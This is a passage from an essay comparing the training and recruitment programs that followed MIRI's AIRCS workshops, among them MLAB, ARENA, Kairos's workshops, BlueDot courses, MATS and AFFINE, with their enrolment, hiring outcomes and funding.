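The teaching was quite different. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week. They rebuilt well-known neural networks from scratch, including GPT-2, an early language model. The schedule had no classes on reasoning and so little on alignment that it surprised some participants, according to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*. Participants heard about alignment mainly in question sessions with researchers and in casual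 conversation. Shlegeris thought alignment research on machine learning systems took basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well learn the skills directly and apply them to alignment later.

MLAB shared an organiser with AIRCS but had a different curriculum. MLAB taught engineers to work with modern machine learning in their research, whereas AIRCS recruited them to help find an alternative to it. MLAB was closer to another scheme Shlegeris had managed at MIRI, which gave people grants to study machine learning for three months.

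Like AIRCS, MLAB helped its sponsor hire. After the first bootcamp, Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants, and made an offer to a fourth participant, who took a job elsewhere. About two thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, so Redwood made four offers among the nine or so who could. MIRI hired six people from sixteen AIRCS workshops. But Redwood had three weeks to get to know people, and had chosen them from a much larger number of applicants. It held a second MLAB in August 2022, planned for about 40 people, and has no plans for a third.

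MLAB's teaching material stayed in use after the bootcamp ended. McDougall and O'Rourke wrote in *ARENA 2.0* (2023) that they had based their course partly on MLAB. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine learning for alignment in London. Its 2023 course also drew on an online curriculum by Jacob Hilton and on feedback from ARENA's first round. They reported that ML4Good, another bootcamp, had asked to use parts of the ARENA material, so some of MLAB's lessons may have reached ML4Good too. Nothing indicates that any of these courses drew on the AIRCS classes.

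ARENA now runs regularly. In January and February 2026, it taught 29 people. For its eighth round, in May and June, it received 571 applications, and 26 people completed the five-week course. Their average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. Six had confirmed full-time jobs in the field by the end, but all had offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about directly because the participants were at ARENA or in the shared office that hosts it.

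However, ARENA does little to introduce newcomers. It describes itself as not truly entry-level, and eight of the 26 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. It also advertises fairly narrowly, to people who already know something about the subject. It is cautious partly because the skills it teaches are just as useful for making AI more powerful, so it selects partly for applicants likely to go into safety. Earlier rounds had more mid-career software engineers, who were closer to the AIRCS audience. In the eighth round, only four participants had more than a year of professional software engineering experience, and twelve had doctorates or were working towards them.

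### A few days in the same house

The nearest equivalent for a short stay with other newcomers to the subject is a workshop by the Global Challenges Project (GCP). Its three-day workshops cover biosecurity as well as AI safety. GCP planned six for 2025, in places such as Boston and Oxford. Each typically has 20 to 35 participants, who pay $35 towards meals and accommodation, according to GCP's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*. Some also receive help with travel costs.

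The Global Challenges Project also welcomes people who are not yet convinced that AI safety and biosecurity are top priorities. Its *Advice for Applying to Our Workshops* asks for a demonstrated interest in these fields and recommends some introductory reading beforehand. However, the workshops were designed for students, and not especially for technical ones.

The people running GCP left for other jobs, and around the start of 2026 it moved to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 to bring people into AI safety. In Kairos's announcement of the move, Topaz wrote that such workshops were a good entry point "especially for generalists and non-technical talent". AIRCS was aimed at computer scientists instead.

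Kairos has since expanded the series. Kairos (2026) expected to run six workshops of about 30 people between June and November, or roughly 180 places in half a year. AIRCS had about 120 places in each of its two full years. Kairos also plans workshops for other audiences, including people in mid-career, and these could resemble AIRCS more than GCP does now.

Kairos considers short, in-person workshops among the most effective ways of bringing people into the field, and it knows of nothing better for moving people who have already heard about AI safety into full-time work. This is encouraging for the AIRCS format, but Kairos made these claims while hiring for a new workshops team in the same announcement, and it gave no separate job figures for GCP. Topaz's earlier estimate put GCP's effect on participants only "within an order of magnitude" of that of SPAR, a remote mentorship program that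 costs about the same per person, so GCP could be several times better or worse.

ML4Good runs longer programs. ML4Good (2026) advertised four eight-day bootcamps in Britain and France for September and October, with about 20 people in each. Two were technical and two were about governance and strategy. Teaching, meals and accommodation were free, but most participants paid for their own travel. ML4Good wants people who have already taken a first step, such as an introductory course or extensive reading.

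The closest match to AIRCS in length was a four-day residential experiment in Berkeley, which the training organisation BlueDot ran from 31 August to 3 September 2026 and describes in *Context Week*. The 24 participants included people exploring AI safety and people already working in it. They read primary sources on AI capabilities and risks, discussed them in small groups and compared strategies for responding to advanced AI. They also spoke individually with practitioners and received feedback on their career plans. This combination of argument and career advice is very like the AI half of an AIRCS workshop, but BlueDot says the experiment has concluded, and there is no sign so far of a regular series.

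AFFINE, a seminar held in a Czech chateau from 28 April to 28 May 2026, resembled AIRCS more in its ideas. Its organisers believe researchers still lack the right concepts for stating the alignment problem, and that pressure to produce results quickly pushes newcomers towards easier problems. In 2018, MIRI gave a similar reason for its "deconfusion" research. AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* offered free food and accommodation, and thirty people attended.

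The organisers had trouble persuading participants that nobody would judge them on output. One participant recalled a compulsory session, halfway through, at which the organisers told everyone to stop concentrating on work they could show to others. *AFFINE*, the organisers' retrospective, reports that participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 on average, but warns against paying much attention to such numbers. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January. The month-long format would exclude many of the working programmers who could manage four days in Bodega Bay.

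### Thousands of newcomers

Far more people now learn the basic arguments online. BlueDot had more than 10,000 alumni by November 2026. Its courses on AI strategy, technical safety, governance and biosecurity are free and take 25 to 40 hours. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* says participants can finish the technical course in six days or spread it over six weeks. They read and write on their own, then discuss the material by video call in expert-led groups of about eight. By number of participants, these courses are easily the largest replacement for any part of AIRCS.

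BlueDot reports that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. The comparable figure for AIRCS was about one in twenty, but CFAR counted only jobs and internships in technical safety research, while BlueDot also trains people for policy and biosecurity. BlueDot's figure also doesn't measure how many graduates would have found such roles without the course.

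People who want to do research can then apply for a mentor. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos, which runs it, expected to accept well over 500 people. MATS offers fewer places and much more support. Its next round, from January to April 2027, lasts twelve weeks and pays $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. MATS has 631 alumni, up from 446 when it advertised its summer 2026 round. Of those who finished before 2026, 75% work in AI safety or security. MATS selects people who already want to do this work and pays them to do it for three months, which makes the high rate less surprising.

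Someone entering the field may now pass through several of these programs. ML4Good suggests a BlueDot course as preparation, and some ML4Good and ARENA alumni have gone on to MATS. In four days at AIRCS, a programmer could hear the arguments for the first time, meet researchers and impress a possible employer. The newer route takes longer, but it teaches skills that a four-day workshop could not and leads to many more employers.

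AIRCS sought out functional programmers, among others, while most later programs choose from the many applicants who are already interested in AI risk. Kairos reported that many more people now readily grasp the danger of losing control of AI, and that many applicants say recent events, such as the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, drew them to the subject. There is therefore less need to fly programmers to California to introduce them to the arguments. But experienced engineers who would never think of applying probably get less attention than they did from AIRCS.

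### Hiring for the whole field

AIRCS depended on MIRI and could not survive a change in MIRI's plans. Most of the later programs depend on funders who want the whole field to grow, so they can survive a change of plan at any one employer. Open Philanthropy, which had supported MIRI, lists BlueDot, MATS and ML4Good among the training programs it has funded. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. BlueDot says in *Startup studio* that it has raised $34 million since 2022.

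Their recruiting is similarly broad. Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after attending one of its programs. It used an AI agent to search for former participants and then checked each case by hand. Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a shared database that employers and training programs can use to find promising people. Participants can see what it contains about them and opt out, which is more openness than Milchior encountered as an applicant to AIRCS.

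MIRI still uses a program to find staff, but for different work. Its governance team's 2026 fellowship was to be mostly remote, with an opening week in Berkeley. yams and colleagues said openly that one of its main goals was to find full-time hires. Fellows receive $1,200 a week and work on a research project, such as how to detect AI training on monitored chips or how governments could monitor chip production during a halt in AI development.

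Of the four things AIRCS did, MIRI has most clearly continued this one. MIRI should learn more about how someone works from the fellowship than it did from four days of classes and conversation. But it asks for experience in research or policy, so the fellowship is unlikely to bring in programmers who are new to AI risk.

### Reasoning skills

None of the newer programs clearly continues AIRCS's reasoning classes. AIRCS spent about half its time on them, and no newer program comes close to that. BlueDot's Context Week included debates in which participants argued for assigned positions, which is good practice in taking an opposing view seriously. *AFFINE* mentions plans for workshops on methods of thinking, to accompany its work on alignment theory. Neither is a course in noticing and correcting one's own errors, and "circling" does not appear in any of the newer curricula.

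CFAR still teaches reasoning techniques at its mainline workshops, but without the classes on AI. A programmer who wanted both parts of AIRCS today would have to attend two separate programs and work out alone how to apply the techniques to AI risk.
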